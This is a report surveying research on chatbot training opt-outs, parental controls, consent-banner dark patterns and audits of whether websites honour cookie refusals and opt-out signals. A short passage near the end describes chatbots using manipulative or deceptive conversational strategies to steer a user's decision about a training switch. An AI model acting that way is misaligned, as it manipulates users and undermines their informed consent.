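Malki and colleagues showed participants a mock settings page and asked what would happen if they opted out of training. Just over half (54%) correctly answered that the company would not train on their data in future but the model would keep what it had already learned. Another 36% thought the model would lose what it had learned from them, and 10% thought the company would keep training on their data. Nearly half expected that deleting their chats would remove their influence from the model within days.

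The belief held by the 36% favours the provider. If opting out could undo past training, a person could reasonably wait to opt out until she had something to hide.

Kwesi and colleagues audited 87 chatbot apps and listed nine common controls, including deleting a conversation, using the chatbot without an account, and opting out of training. They then asked 354 participants to imagine talking to a new chatbot about anxiety, depression or a troubled relationship. Each participant read about four of the nine controls, one at a time, and rated how each would change their willingness to use the chatbot, how protected they would feel, and how helpful they expected it to be.

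The ability to delete a conversation scored near the top on all three measures. The training opt-out scored much lower. It ranked last on the feeling of protection and second to last on willingness, above only local processing, which keeps the computation on the user's own device.

The opt-out reassured people, but less than the option to delete a conversation did. The scores compare each control with that delete option, not with having no control, so they don't show that the opt-out put people off, although some of the paper's wording suggests it. A rough calculation from the published estimates suggests that at least half of typical participants said the opt-out would make them more willing to use the chatbot, and at most about one in eight said less willing. For deletion, at least three-quarters said more willing.

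The written answers help to explain why. Many people did not know what training involves. One could not tell whether it "trains only my chatbot or everyone's chatbot", and others feared that their words would turn up in a stranger's conversation. Some apparently learned only from the opt-out switch that companies train on chats, and they did not welcome the news. Twenty-four people understood the switch but resented being expected to give away something valuable for free. People at least think they understand deletion, and it also spares them from rereading what they wrote on a bad day.

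Across all the controls, 34% of participants doubted that the controls would work as promised, and 17% thought that nothing would protect them. These doubts are reasonable because users cannot check whether the company has obeyed a setting. The confusion may also be worse than the answers suggest, because the researchers excluded people who failed two or more comprehension questions about the controls.

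What people choose in a hypothetical situation is a weak guide to what they do when they are in distress. Kwesi and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's stated privacy intentions matched their behaviour fairly well, but that research did not cover emotional crises.

### What people expect to stay private

People share sensitive information with chatbots even though they are not confident it will stay private. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 US users of ChatGPT, and 82% rated their conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. On average, respondents considered them more sensitive than emails and less sensitive than phone calls. They rated their belief that their chats would stay private at an average of 40 on a scale from 0 to 100. Of those surveyed, 47% had discussed their health with ChatGPT and 35% their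 finances.

Americans are even more pessimistic about AI in general. In Pew Research Center's *Americans largely think AI will make their personal information less secure* (2026), 71% expected this and 3% expected AI to make their information more secure. People who already expect their information to become less secure have little reason to look for a setting.

Tran and colleagues also tested how much consent matters. They showed each participant 30 short scenarios in which someone shared the participant's ChatGPT conversations, and varied who received them, for what purpose, and whether the user had agreed. Participants rated the sharing 38 on average on a 100-point scale of appropriateness. Not telling people lowered the score by about four points compared with asking them first, while telling them without asking scored about the same as asking. This is weak support for offering an opt-out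 with a notice, because people disapproved of most of the scenarios whatever the procedure.

Many users protect themselves by being careful about what they type. In Grosse and Ebert's survey, 37% of those who used chatbots in their free time reported not using them with sensitive information at all. Another 13% always edited such details out, and a quarter never did. Users would have less need to do this if providers did not train on their conversations by default. They may also be worse at it than they think. Grosse and Ebert point out that someone who asks what to do about their depression may not notice that they have disclosed anything.

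Understanding the controls also requires knowing where the data goes. In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people to book a hotel through ChatGPT, which passed the request to Expedia, and through Gemini, which used Google's own hotel service. Participants also drew where they thought their information went. Their drawings for ChatGPT were simpler, and they trusted it more, even though it involved a second company. With 21 interviews, this is at most a hint that people can feel safer because they have overlooked part of the system.

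### What the providers know and do not publish

Nearly all of these figures are self-reports from people paid a small fee through online panels, who may be more comfortable with technology than most. They may also misremember, confuse the training switch with deleting their history, or give the answer that sounds responsible. If they overreport opting out, the true rates are lower than 7% or 14%. However, most of the answers predate newer screens, such as the one on which Anthropic made users choose. Opt-out rates may be much higher where users must see the setting before they can continue.

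Providers could answer this question, since they have to record each user's choice to honour it, but no chatbot provider appears to publish the share of users who have opted out. That share, broken down by whether people were shown the choice at sign-up or had to look for it, would be more informative than all the surveys above. It would also show a regulator how much the control limits the provider.

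### When the choice belongs to a parent

Parental controls give the work of preventing harm to a parent, who is neither the provider nor the user. OpenAI introduced them in ChatGPT on 29 September 2025, about a month after the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company. A parent and a teenager must both agree to link their accounts. The parent can then set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, switch off voice, memory and image generation, and opt out of having the teenager's conversations used for training. Stricter content rules apply automatically once the accounts are linked, and only the parent can relax them. Parents can't read the conversations, but OpenAI may alert them if its systems and reviewers find signs that the child is in danger. The teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, and OpenAI then notifies the parent.

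In March 2025 Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, began offering parents a weekly email showing how long their teenager spent on the service and with which characters, but not what they discussed. That year Google opened Gemini to children under 13 whose parents manage their accounts, and parents who objected had to turn it off. In October Meta promised controls that would let parents block its AI characters.

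Two of these companies soon went beyond their controls and added restrictions that didn't depend on parents doing anything. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters in November 2025, and in January 2026 Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters until it had a new version ready.

Chatbot companies do not appear to publish how many families use their parental controls, but some figures exist for social media. The Washington Post reported in January 2024 that fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision switched on at the end of 2022, and that only a single-digit percentage of the parents involved had changed any settings. That same month, Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, told US senators that Snapchat had about 20 million teenage users in the country and that about 400,000 of them (2%) had linked their accounts to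 a parent's.

It is less clear how much supervision helps the families who use it. Meta and the University of Chicago studied this in an internal project called MYST (Meta and Youth Social Emotional Trends), which surveyed about 1,000 teenagers and their parents. The results came out in February 2026 at a trial in Los Angeles, where a young woman was suing Meta and YouTube over harm she said their apps had done to her. TechCrunch reported that the researchers found almost no association between parents' supervision and how well teenagers controlled their own social media use. Teenagers who had been through more adverse life events reported less control.

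This evidence is weaker than it sounded in court. A survey taken at one time can't separate the effects of supervision from its causes. If parents supervise most closely when a child is already struggling, supervision could help and still show no association. The teenagers' answers were also self-assessments, and they were about social media, not chatbots. A 2024 review of research on parental control tools by Mariya Stoilova, Monica Bulger and Sonia Livingstone found studies with good effects, bad effects and none, so MYST's result is not unusual.

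Controls can also fail because users can get around them. Soon after ChatGPT's parental controls launched, Geoffrey Fowler of The Washington Post bypassed them within minutes by logging out and creating a new account. OpenAI had warned that a determined person could bypass its safeguards.

The companies have a reasonable case for these tools. Families disagree about what a 14-year-old may discuss with an AI system, and parents know their own child. One rule for everyone would be too strict for some and too lax for others. If providers showed parents every conversation, teenagers might stop asking about things they can't raise at home. The US government takes a similar view. Its AI policy framework of March 2026, which Kwesi and colleagues discuss, relies on parents' "account controls" to protect minors from self-harm and describes parents as "best equipped" to manage what their children do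 online.

Kwesi and colleagues object that this assumes people understand the controls, which many of the adults in their study did not. Critics also say that parental controls leave some children out. A parental control works only if a parent knows about it, gets the child to agree, chooses sensible settings and responds to an alert. As with the training opt-out, each condition reduces the share of families protected. The conditions are hardest to meet in households where the parents are absent, overworked or part of the problem. If MYST's findings on adverse events are right, children in those households are often the ones who need help most. When something goes wrong, the provider can say that the parents had the tools, and courts have begun to hear that argument.

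Providers can protect minors without relying on parents to act. Since January 2026 OpenAI has estimated users' ages from how they use ChatGPT, and it applies its teenage safeguards to accounts that seem to belong to minors. Adults who are misclassified have to prove their age to get the ordinary version back. Instagram has used protective defaults for teenagers since September 2024, and those under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen them. Meta reported in April 2025 that 97% of 13- to 15-year-olds had kept them. Meta's figure doesn't measure how well the settings work or how many children had lied about their age, but the defaults applied even to children whose parents had never opened the settings.

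## How far does the design of the screen decide the answer?

A dark pattern is an interface design that steers people to a choice they would not otherwise make. Four kinds are common on consent screens.

When "Accept all" is on the first screen and refusing takes extra clicks through a link such as "Settings", a visitor who only wants to read an article accepts because it is quicker. A preset box or toggle records the company's choice as the answer of anyone who presses the button without reading. Unequal buttons, such as a bright "Accept" beside a grey "Decline", draw attention to the answer the company prefers. Repeated asking relies on users getting tired of refusing, because the company needs them to accept only once.

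For *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues examined 680 popular UK websites that used one of the five largest consent management platforms, which supply ready-made cookie banners and record users' answers. Half the sites had no "Reject all" button, and 56% had optional boxes ticked in advance. Only 11.8% met three minimum conditions that the researchers drew from EU law: an explicit act of consent, refusal as easy as acceptance, and no boxes ticked in advance.

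### Early field tests

Between November 2018 and March 2019, Utz, Degeling and colleagues showed different cookie notices to 82,890 visitors to a German e-commerce site (*(Un)informed Consent*, 2019). One version listed categories of cookies with a box beside each. Of the people who submitted an answer, 83.55% accepted everything when the boxes were already ticked, compared with 0.16% when they were unticked.

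Neither figure measures what people wanted. In both versions, most of those who answered pressed "Submit" without touching the boxes, so the preset determined what they accepted. Cookiebot, a consent management platform, gave the researchers records from about 2,000 websites, and the gap there was just as wide, with 98.84% accepting everything when the boxes were preset and 5.59% when they were not. When the German site offered two equal buttons, more people accepted than declined, so 0.16% can't be the share of people who tolerate cookies.

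Highlighting the button had a smaller effect. On a notice that offered only "Accept", it raised the share of mobile visitors who clicked from 39% to 51%. But the plain version was a text link, which people may not have recognised as a button. All these results come from one site where most visitors stayed less than ten seconds.

Nouwens and colleagues had 40 people in the US install a browser extension that inserted consent pop-ups in eight designs into their ordinary browsing and recorded 32 answers per person. Removing "Reject all" from the first page raised acceptance by 22 to 23 percentage points. People did not go beyond the first page in 93% of cases, and they agreed to a particular selection of purposes or companies in only 17 of the 1,280 answers.

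Most of the participants were young and had a university degree, so the size of the effect may differ for other people. The researchers showed participants their own answers afterwards and counted 25 whose choices did not match their ideal settings. That count is generous because it includes 11 people who had "somewhat" agreed that the two matched.

### What one extra click does

A consent management platform changed its banner in August 2022, which gave researchers a much larger test. *I Refuse if You Let Me* (Jha, Trevisan and colleagues, 2023) analysed 4 million answers on 434 websites from July to early October. At first, anyone who wanted to refuse had to open a second window and submit a choice there. From 25 August, visitors from countries under the GDPR also saw a "Reject All" button on the first screen.

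In the countries that got the button, the share of people refusing at least some cookies jumped from 3.5% to 20.6%. It stayed at around 2% in North and Latin America, where the banner did not change. Nobody assigned visitors to banners at random, but such a sudden jump in only those countries is hard to explain any other way. The headline number of 4 million is misleading because 93% of the answers came from Latin America, and the jump is based on only 71,640. The platform also recorded nothing about people who ignored the banner.

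These figures give a value for "act", which in the earlier formula is the share of unwilling people who use a control they know about. If 20.6% of people refuse when refusing takes one click and 3.5% refuse when it takes several, the extra clicks stop about five in six of those who would have refused with one click.

The platform made the change after the French data protection authority fined Google and Facebook in January 2022 for making cookies harder to refuse than to accept. *ConsentDiff at Scale* (Guo, 2026) tracked 2,400 websites for nine months and found a similar response after regulators announced enforcement. Visible "Reject all" buttons became more common by 9.3 percentage points, and preset boxes less common by 4.8. Regulators can therefore raise the number of refusals by enforcing rules on screen design alone, though a refusal only helps if the company honours it.

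### A randomised test in ordinary browsing

*Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025) is the most convincing of these experiments because it randomised the banners across thousands of real websites. The researchers paid 563 US adults, who mainly used Chrome, to install a browser extension. When a participant first visited a website, the extension could show one of six banners, picked at random for that person and that site. The extension passed the participant's answer to the site's own consent form if there was one, so the choices often had real consequences. Participants first visited 20 assigned websites and then browsed as usual for a week.

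The neutral banner showed "Cookie settings", "Accept all" and "Reject all" with equal prominence. The table covers the week of ordinary browsing. Its first row shows what people did on the neutral banner, and the other rows show the change from it in percentage points.

| Banner | Accept all | Reject all | Close without choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 61% | 14% | 22% |
| "Reject all" behind "Settings" | +5 | −9 | +2 |
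| "Accept all" behind "Settings" | −43 | +9 | +30 |
| "Accept all" on top | +4 | 0 | −4 |
| "Accept all" on top, others grey | +3 | −2 | −2 |

Hiding "Reject all" cut refusals by about two-thirds. On the assigned websites, where people paid more attention, it cut them by about three-quarters, a drop of 17.8 percentage points from 24%. Fewer than half of the people this deterred from refusing accepted all cookies instead. The others closed the banner, or opened the settings and allowed some cookies. Changing the order or colour of the buttons changed answers by four points at most.

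Hiding "Accept all" had a much bigger effect, although no real company would do it. People who are happy to accept cookies do not look for a hidden button either. An extra click changes what people choose because most of them care only a little about the answer, whichever way they lean.

Many people close the banner without choosing an option. This was the second most common response in ordinary browsing, and it became more common as the week went on. Afterwards, 52% of participants said they believed that closing a banner rejects cookies, and 22% that it accepts them. On most US websites, closing it accepts them. The researchers estimate that about 30% of people meant to refuse, but only 14% pressed "Reject all" on the neutral banner. So even without dark patterns, about half of the intended refusals were not registered, and the website could treat those people as having consented.

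The experiment also tested whether frequent banners wear people down. Some participants saw a banner at most every ten minutes and others at most every hour, and the two groups' choices did not differ significantly. This is weak evidence about how people respond when a company keeps asking, because each banner came from a new website and no website asked again after a refusal.

### Most people accept a neutral banner

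On the neutral banner, 65% accepted all cookies on the assigned websites and 61% in ordinary browsing. Most people therefore accepted without being manipulated, although critics often attribute high acceptance rates to manipulation. A company confident that its users were willing would have no reason to hide the option to refuse, though companies cite the same rates as proof of willingness.

The figures of 61% to 65% may overstate people's willingness. Jin (2026), an economist at the University of Maryland who discussed the paper at the FTC, asked whether people accept because they want what cookies offer or because they fear that the website will stop working. Of the participants who accepted everything, 39% said they trusted the website, 22% found accepting easier and 18% wanted the site to work properly. In Utz and colleagues' survey, 28 of 94 people thought that declining would shut them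 out of the website.

"Accept all" also combines cookie uses that people judge differently. Of the few participants in Farronato and colleagues' study who chose cookies by category, 83% allowed cookies that store preferences or make the site work, and only 7% allowed advertising cookies. People who choose by category may be unusually wary. The sample may lean the other way, since people who install a browsing recorder for $7.50 are probably less worried about tracking than average. Apple makes iPhone apps ask before tracking, and about 44% of people agreed in 2024, though Apple's wording discourages agreement.

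Even after these deductions, a large share of people seem content to accept. Fewer than 4% of participants were unsure what cookies do, and most could name both a benefit and a drawback of sharing data. A fair screen would therefore increase refusals considerably, but many people would still agree.

### Would one choice for every website be better?

Farronato and colleagues also estimated which arrangement would leave users best off. In their model, people give each option on the banner a value and tend to pick the highest. Rejecting cookies counts as zero. Reaching an option behind "Settings" has a cost:

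value of a hidden option = value of the option − cost of the extra click

The data fit three groups of people, whom the researchers call acceptors (45%), discerners (37%) and rejectors (18%). Discerners mildly favour accepting and are more willing to customise. For rejectors, accepting cookies is worth −4.96. When a banner has no visible "Reject all", the extra click needed to refuse through the settings is worth −2.65 to them. A rejector who believes that closing the banner also refuses cookies will probably close it instead, because closing is worth about −0.92 to her on the first day of the study. The website then sets its cookies anyway, and she ends up with the outcome worth −4.96.

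To express these values in dollars, the researchers priced the time the extra click takes, about four seconds, at each person's hourly wage and multiplied it by the 53 websites a typical participant visited in a week. The table gives the gain per person per week compared with the usual US banner, which hides "Reject all" and treats closing as acceptance.

| Arrangement | Average user | Rejectors |
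|---|---|---|
| Neutral banner, closing means refusing (EU norm) | $0.55 | $3.54 |
| Neutral banner, closing means accepting | $0.62 | $2.51 |
| The same, and users know what closing does | $0.86 | $3.23 |
| Browser accepts for everyone | $3.78 | $3.00 |
| Browser refuses for everyone | $2.95 | $7.66 |
| One choice per person, made in the browser | $4.60 | $7.66 |

Letting people choose once in their browser is much better for them than any consent banner. On average, a browser that refuses for everyone is also much better than any banner, even though most people would rather accept. Nearly all the gain comes from people not having to spend about seven seconds answering each banner.

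The banner design that the paper presents as best is neutral and treats closing as accepting. On average it beats the EU norm by seven cents a week, because a majority gains a little, but rejectors lose about a dollar a week. The paper's description of the model also reverses users' beliefs about closing the banner, stating that 52% expect it to mean acceptance. If the calculation contains the same mistake, the ranking of the banners could change. The browser result would probably hold, since it depends mostly on time.

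The dollar figures are based on every website having a banner, which is not currently the case in the US. They also depend on the browser asking its question neutrally, everyone answering it, and websites complying. Jin points out that websites could get round a browser setting with new pop-ups or by recognising a device from its technical features, as happened after Apple introduced its prompt. The model also treats people's choices as a guide to their interests and leaves out effects on others, so it misses the harms in Solove's aggregation problem, which nobody can foresee when they click.

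### Subscription offers and opt-out forms

Cookie choices are low stakes, so people might resist dark patterns better when money is involved. Luguri and Strahilevitz tested this in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021) with offers of identity-theft protection. Their samples were large and resembled the US online population in age, race, education and region, according to Strahilevitz's 2022 slides for California's privacy agency. Participants believed they would have to pay, and the researchers told them afterwards that they would not.

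*Dark Patterns*, from the University of Chicago Law School, found that people who saw an aggressive set of dark patterns were about four times as likely to subscribe as people who saw a plain offer. It says many of them signed up by accident for something they did not want. Believing that money was at stake did not protect them.

California was the first US state to ban certain dark patterns. Its rules require the path to the more private option to be no longer or harder than the path to the less private one. For *Dark Patterns in the Opt-Out Process*, Van Tran, Aarushi Mehrotra and colleagues tried in March 2024 to ask 330 websites to stop selling or sharing a fictitious Californian's data. They could not submit the request on 37 of them. Some pages were broken, and others told the user to send an email, make a phone call or log in.

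Of the 292 websites that received a request through a form or settings, 61% required personal information, and 66 of these asked for a home address. One company accepted a request to stop selling data or to stop sharing it, but not both at once. Nearly half of the websites that combined a form with privacy switches required more than nine clicks.

The audit measured how hard the companies made it to refuse, not how many people gave up. The researchers' labels also agreed poorly for some of the subtler patterns, such as misleading wording. Clicks and form fields are easier to count, and they showed clear obstacles a year after the stricter rules took effect. Companies can break design rules as easily as any others if they don't expect anyone to check.

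Design can also make refusal easier. *(Un)clear and (In)conspicuous* (2020) reports that, in experiments on an earlier version of California's opt-out, a banner with a single opt-out button and no "accept" button significantly increased the number of people who opted out.

### Do the results carry over to AI settings?

People see cookie banners many times a week and dismiss them by habit. They may see a chatbot's consent screen only once, at sign-up, or never, if the switch is in a menu. A switch in a menu is like a cookie banner that puts refusal behind "Settings", except that no banner reminds people they have a choice. In Malki and colleagues' survey, 7% of users had opted out of training, which is not far from the 1–4% who refused cookies when it took several clicks. The two groups and questions differ, so the similarity may be partly coincidence. But it is consistent with the behaviour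 of the ten students who never looked for the switch until the researchers showed it to them.

Screens that people can't avoid are closer to those in the experiments. Anthropic's 2025 pop-up had a large "Accept" button and a smaller training toggle that was already on. Judging by the banner studies, the preset toggle probably mattered much more than the size of the button. The German site's 84% is still a poor forecast for a chatbot, because that site's visitors were there only briefly, while Anthropic's users had used the product for longer and had several weeks to decide.

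It is also unclear from the cookie figures how many people would consent if shown a neutral AI screen. Farronato and colleagues' participants were less willing to accept cookies on sensitive websites (adult, political and government), and most ChatGPT users consider their conversations sensitive. But participants were also about seven percentage points more likely to accept on websites they normally visited, and people tend to use the same chatbot repeatedly.

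The case for a single browser-level choice is weaker for AI, because its main benefit is saving time across dozens of websites a week, and few people use dozens of chatbots. Putting both answers on one screen would still help, and would take each user a few seconds once. In the experiments, refusing took more clicks, but with Google's old Gemini switch it also meant giving up chat history. The experiments did not test that loss, which could deter people who would willingly click five times.

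A chatbot can also influence the choice through what it writes. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) defines dark patterns in language models as manipulative or deceptive strategies used in conversation, and distinguishes them from tricks of screen design. A user who is unsure about a training switch may well ask the chatbot what the switch does. The reply then shapes her decision as much as the switch's label does, and an inspector who looks only at the settings page will not see that reply.

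## When people say no, does the provider stop?

The earlier calculation used an invented figure of 90% for the share of refusals that a provider obeys. For websites, researchers can measure this share, because cookies and connections to trackers pass through the visitor's browser, where anyone can record them.

### How to test a refusal

Researchers test a cookie banner with a crawler, a program that opens websites automatically. The crawler starts with an empty browser, loads the site and clicks the button for refusing. It then opens a few more pages and lists the cookies it has received. Next, it clears the browser and visits again, giving a different answer or none. If advertising cookies still arrive after a refusal, the refusal did not fully work.

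Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues (2024) ran a very large test of this kind in *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance*. They successfully crawled 85,443 of 97,090 websites popular in 15 European countries, using German internet addresses. The crawler visited each site up to five times, to accept cookies, refuse them, close the banner, save the preset choices and do nothing. One machine-learning model recognised the buttons, and another guessed each cookie's purpose from features such as its name and expiry date. The researchers flagged a site only if it set at least two advertising or analytics cookies, so that a single wrong guess would not be enough.

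Of the 16,231 sites with a button for refusing, 65.4% still set such cookies after the crawler refused them. Among the top 1,000 sites in each country, 70% ignored refusals, compared with about 57% of sites far down the rankings, although the popular sites were more likely to offer the button.

The researchers checked 500 sites by hand. The crawler had wrongly flagged five of the 54 sites it listed as ignoring refusals, but it had missed another 29 that did ignore them. It is therefore more likely to miss a violation than to flag a compliant site. Some sites claim that their legitimate interests allow these cookies without consent, but only 16.2% of the violating sites relied on this argument, and a taskforce of European regulators has rejected it. The researchers attribute the violations to a mixture of ignorance and malice.

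### How much tracking does a refusal prevent?

Counting offending sites puts a site with two stray cookies in the same group as one that tracks people as heavily after they refuse as before. Clarke and Mehrnezhad (2026), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility*, measured the amount of tracking instead. In May 2026 they crawled 3,000 websites from the UK, of which 2,061 loaded and 1,058 had a cookie banner. They counted the requests each page sent to known trackers, waiting a minute per page to catch late ones.

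| | Average tracker requests per site | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Before any answer | 43.4 | 16 |
| After accepting | 218.5 | 51 |
| After refusing | 44.5 | 18 |

Refusing prevents about 80% of the tracker requests that accepting would bring, based on the averages, or about 65%, based on the medians. The rows cover somewhat different sites, because the crawler could accept on 899 sites but refuse on only 602. But on the 590 sites where it could compare the two answers, refusing led to fewer requests on 451, the same number on 101 and more on 38.

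The amount of tracking after a refusal is almost the same as before any answer. When a visitor says no, most sites seem to add no more trackers but leave running those they started when the page loaded. This probably explains much of the 65.4% as well, since Bouhoula and colleagues found that 73.4% of sites with a banner had set advertising or analytics cookies before the visitor answered. Some of the remaining requests in the 2026 crawl may be lawful, because since February 2026 the UK has let sites use certain analytics cookies without asking.

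The value of "honoured" in the earlier formula therefore depends on what counts as obedience. It is about 35% if only a site that stops completely counts, and about 80% if every prevented request counts. The invented opt-out from the first section would stop about 3% of the unwanted use at the lower value and 6.7% at the higher, instead of 7.6%.

Websites ignore cookie refusals at similar rates under very different laws. Tang, Bui and Shin (2025), in *Navigating Cookie Consent Violations Across the Globe*, visited the same websites from eight English-speaking places in October 2024. They found 1,793 sites with banners from OneTrust or Cookiebot, two large consent management platforms, and could analyse the settings of 1,312. The share of sites that ignored a refusal ranged from 81% in Australia to 88% in California. It was 86% in Ireland, which is under the GDPR, and 85% in Michigan, which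 has no comparable privacy law.

These figures are higher than 65.4% partly because Tang and colleagues made ten rounds of visits and counted a site if it set even one refused cookie in any round. Their cookie counts differ much more between places. In Michigan the average site set 29 cookies belonging to outside companies, compared with 9 in Ireland. European law seems to limit how much visitors are tracked, even though most sites there still make at least one mistake.

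### What a clean browser does not show

The standard test uses a browser with no stored cookies, so it can miss tracking that relies on the cookies people already have. Suppose a woman accepts cookies on a recipe site, and an advertising company stores a cookie with an ID number for her. When she then opens a news site that works with the same company, her browser sends the company her ID number as the page loads, before she has answered the news site's banner.

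In *Intractable Cookie Crumbs*, Rasaii, Dao and colleagues (2025) tested whether refusing cookies on one site stops trackers from receiving cookies accepted on others. Their crawler accepted cookie banners on the first half of a list of 20,000 websites, then visited the second half with those cookies still in the browser. About half of the sites where it could refuse sent at least one old cookie to a tracker before it had answered the banner. Refusing had no immediate effect, and only 25% of these cookies stopped being sent when the crawler reloaded the page.

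Of the 5,915 sites where the crawler accepted, 90 had a cookie paywall, which makes visitors either accept tracking or pay. Those 90 sites set more than 35% of the old cookies that later reached trackers. A person who accepts on a few paywalled sites therefore partly undoes her refusals elsewhere. The researchers had switched off a Firefox feature that keeps each site's cookies separate, so the result applies to browsers without such protection.

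Cookie tests also miss tracking that uses no cookies, such as recognising a device from its technical features. Nor can a crawler detect visitor data that a website passes on from its own servers. But the tests can also exaggerate tracking, because a cookie set after a refusal shows that a company could track the visitor but does not prove that it did.

### Taking back a yes

Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. In *Johnny Can't Revoke Consent Either*, Kancherla, Santos and colleagues (2024) tried to withdraw consent on the 200 most popular websites, navigating by hand because the option could be almost anywhere. Of the 158 sites that loaded, 33 took at least two steps to reach the option to withdraw, although the option to accept had taken none. In an overlapping count, 32 sites sent people elsewhere, for instance by telling them to write an email or delete the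 cookies themselves.

On 69 of the 120 sites that could be checked, advertising and analytics cookies remained after users withdrew consent. The study also examined 281 sites with consent management platforms. Of the 136 that stored the user's answer in the advertising industry's standard format, 22 still had it recorded as "yes" after the withdrawal. On 101 sites, outside companies that had been told of the user's acceptance were not told of the withdrawal.

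Kancherla and colleagues treat this last failure as illegal, but they acknowledge that regulators have set no specific requirements for telling outside companies. A withdrawal is harder to carry out than a refusal because it has to reach everyone who already received the data, not just stop the data at the source. A chatbot user who turns off training after a year of use has the same problem, since her chats may already be in several of the provider's systems.

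### Banner suppliers, regulators and website owners

*A Cross-Country Analysis of GDPR Cookie Banners* (Nouwens, Kristensen and colleagues, 2025) covers 254,148 websites from 31 European countries, visited in August and September 2024. Two-thirds had a banner. The researchers called a banner minimally compliant if it offered accepting and refusing on the first screen with similar prominence, had no optional boxes ticked in advance, and gave some way to choose between purposes. Only 15% of the banners met this standard, mostly because 55% had no visible option to refuse. The researchers did not click the buttons, so the study does not show what the sites did with users' answers.

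The pass rate depended heavily on who supplied the banner. It was 65% for sites using the banner built into Shopify (a platform for online shops), 41% for OneTrust, 17% for Usercentrics, 8% for CookieYes and 4% for Osano. The consent management platform accounted for 17.8% of the variation in compliance between sites, while whether the country's regulator had published guidance accounted for 0.8%. A history of fines in the country made no detectable difference.

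The 17.8% is probably too high. The calculation apparently covers all 270,369 sites the researchers tried to visit, including those with no banner. Those sites have neither a platform nor a compliant banner, which makes platforms look more important. But a rough calculation from the published results for 20 platforms, using only sites with banners, still gives at least 9%, far more than guidance explains.

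Platforms matter this much because thousands of websites use each template they design. Usercentrics, CookieYes and OneTrust together supply more than a third of all the platform banners in the study, and a small website is unlikely to employ anyone who would redesign them. A fine, by contrast, reaches one company, usually years after the violation. Platforms have commercial reasons not to make refusing easy. Tang and colleagues found that the platforms they studied let customers show different banners in different countries, hide "Reject all" where the law allows it, and test which design gets the most people to accept.

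In *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026) reached almost the opposite conclusion: website owners made most of the improvements, and platforms responded little to regulators. They used web archives to replay old versions of 11,364 websites from 30 countries. Among the 2,479 sites that had a banner throughout, the share offering both "accept" and "reject" rose from 2.94% in September 2018 to 30.66% in September 2024. The increase was similar on sites with and without a platform, and no major platform ever had a reject button on all its customers' sites.

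Pressure from regulators appears to improve compliance. Across countries, compliance correlated with the number of cookie cases (0.42, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) and more strongly with published guidance (0.62). In France, reject buttons became much more common within months of the regulator's fines against Google and Facebook. Complaints also appear to work. In May 2021 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, filed complaints about 500 websites that used OneTrust, and 42% of the sites had fixed the problems by August.

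The study by Dimova and colleagues also has weaknesses. The archives captured only about half of the banners that the researchers found by hand, and one of the researchers works for the French regulator. Countries with active regulators may also differ in other ways. Denmark had the highest share of reject buttons in 2024 (61%) with no recorded cookie fines, and Slovakia reached 43% with no recorded cases or guidance.

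The two studies' results partly differ because the studies measured different things. Nouwens and colleagues compared websites at one moment, when a banner's supplier is a good predictor of its design. They measured only whether a country had ever imposed a fine, which misses the effect of a French fine that makes Google change its banner across Europe, and they warn against reading the result as proof that fines do not work. Dimova and colleagues followed changes over time, when a fine or complaint can lead many website owners to act at once. Fines can also work through a platform, as they did when a platform added the "Reject All" button that Jha and colleagues studied.

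Neither study explains why sites keep tracking after a refusal. Tang and colleagues traced most of these failures to the way developers install the banner. The platform's program has to load before any other, and the developer has to label each outside program on the page with a category, such as advertising, so that the platform can block the categories a visitor refuses. An unlabeled program runs regardless of the visitor's choice. On Scientific American's website, for example, Google Analytics kept running after the researchers refused its category.

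The supplier still makes some difference at this stage. Bouhoula and colleagues found that 55% of Cookiebot's customers with a reject button ignored refusals, compared with 82% of sites using the advertising industry's consent framework. Sites more inclined to honor refusals may choose better platforms, and none of these studies can rule that out.

### A refusal that the browser sends

Global Privacy Control is a signal that lets people opt out of the sale or sharing of their data without using banners. Users turn it on through a browser setting or an add-on, and the browser then sends the signal with every request. California requires businesses to respect it. Most people do not send it, partly because neither Chrome nor Safari has the setting built in, as Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured* points out. A California law will require browsers to offer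 such a setting from 2027.

In March 2026 webXray, a privacy analysis company, tested how well businesses comply by visiting 7,587 websites popular in California, each with and without the opt-out signal, according to MLex's *Google, Meta, Microsoft fail to honor opt-outs, WebXray audit finds* (2026). PPC Land's *Audit finds Google, Meta and Microsoft set ad cookies* (2026) reports that the visits came from a residential address in the state, which makes it less likely that sites recognised the crawler and treated it differently. With the signal on, 55% of the sites still set advertising cookies, according to 404 Media's *Google, Microsoft, Meta All Tracking You Even When You Opt Out*.

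The audit also found failure rates of 86% for Google (87% in MLex's summary), 69% for Meta and 50% for Microsoft, the three largest companies. The Record's *Big tech fails to opt-out users requesting not to be tracked* reports that webXray saw Google's server receive the signal and reply with a command to store an advertising cookie called IDE, while Meta's tracking code did not check for the signal. Banners from three consent management platforms that Google had certified still let tracking through in 77–91% of cases when the visitor declined.

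All three companies disputed the findings:

| | Failure rate | The company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 86% | The audit misunderstands its products, and it honours opt-outs that advertisers and publishers pass on. |
| Meta | 69% | The signal restricts sharing and not collection, and advertisers may send Meta only data they have the right to share. |
| Microsoft | 50% | It stops sharing data for personalised advertising, but some cookies are necessary for operations. |

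The companies' replies have some merit because the Californian rule covers selling and sharing data, while webXray counted cookies. Microsoft could set an operational cookie and still comply. Meta called the audit a marketing ploy, and webXray does benefit from the attention. In The Markup's *Websites break California privacy law at 'industrial scale,' survey finds*, webXray's founder, Tim Libert, answered that he had worked on cookie policy at Google and knew it better than anyone.

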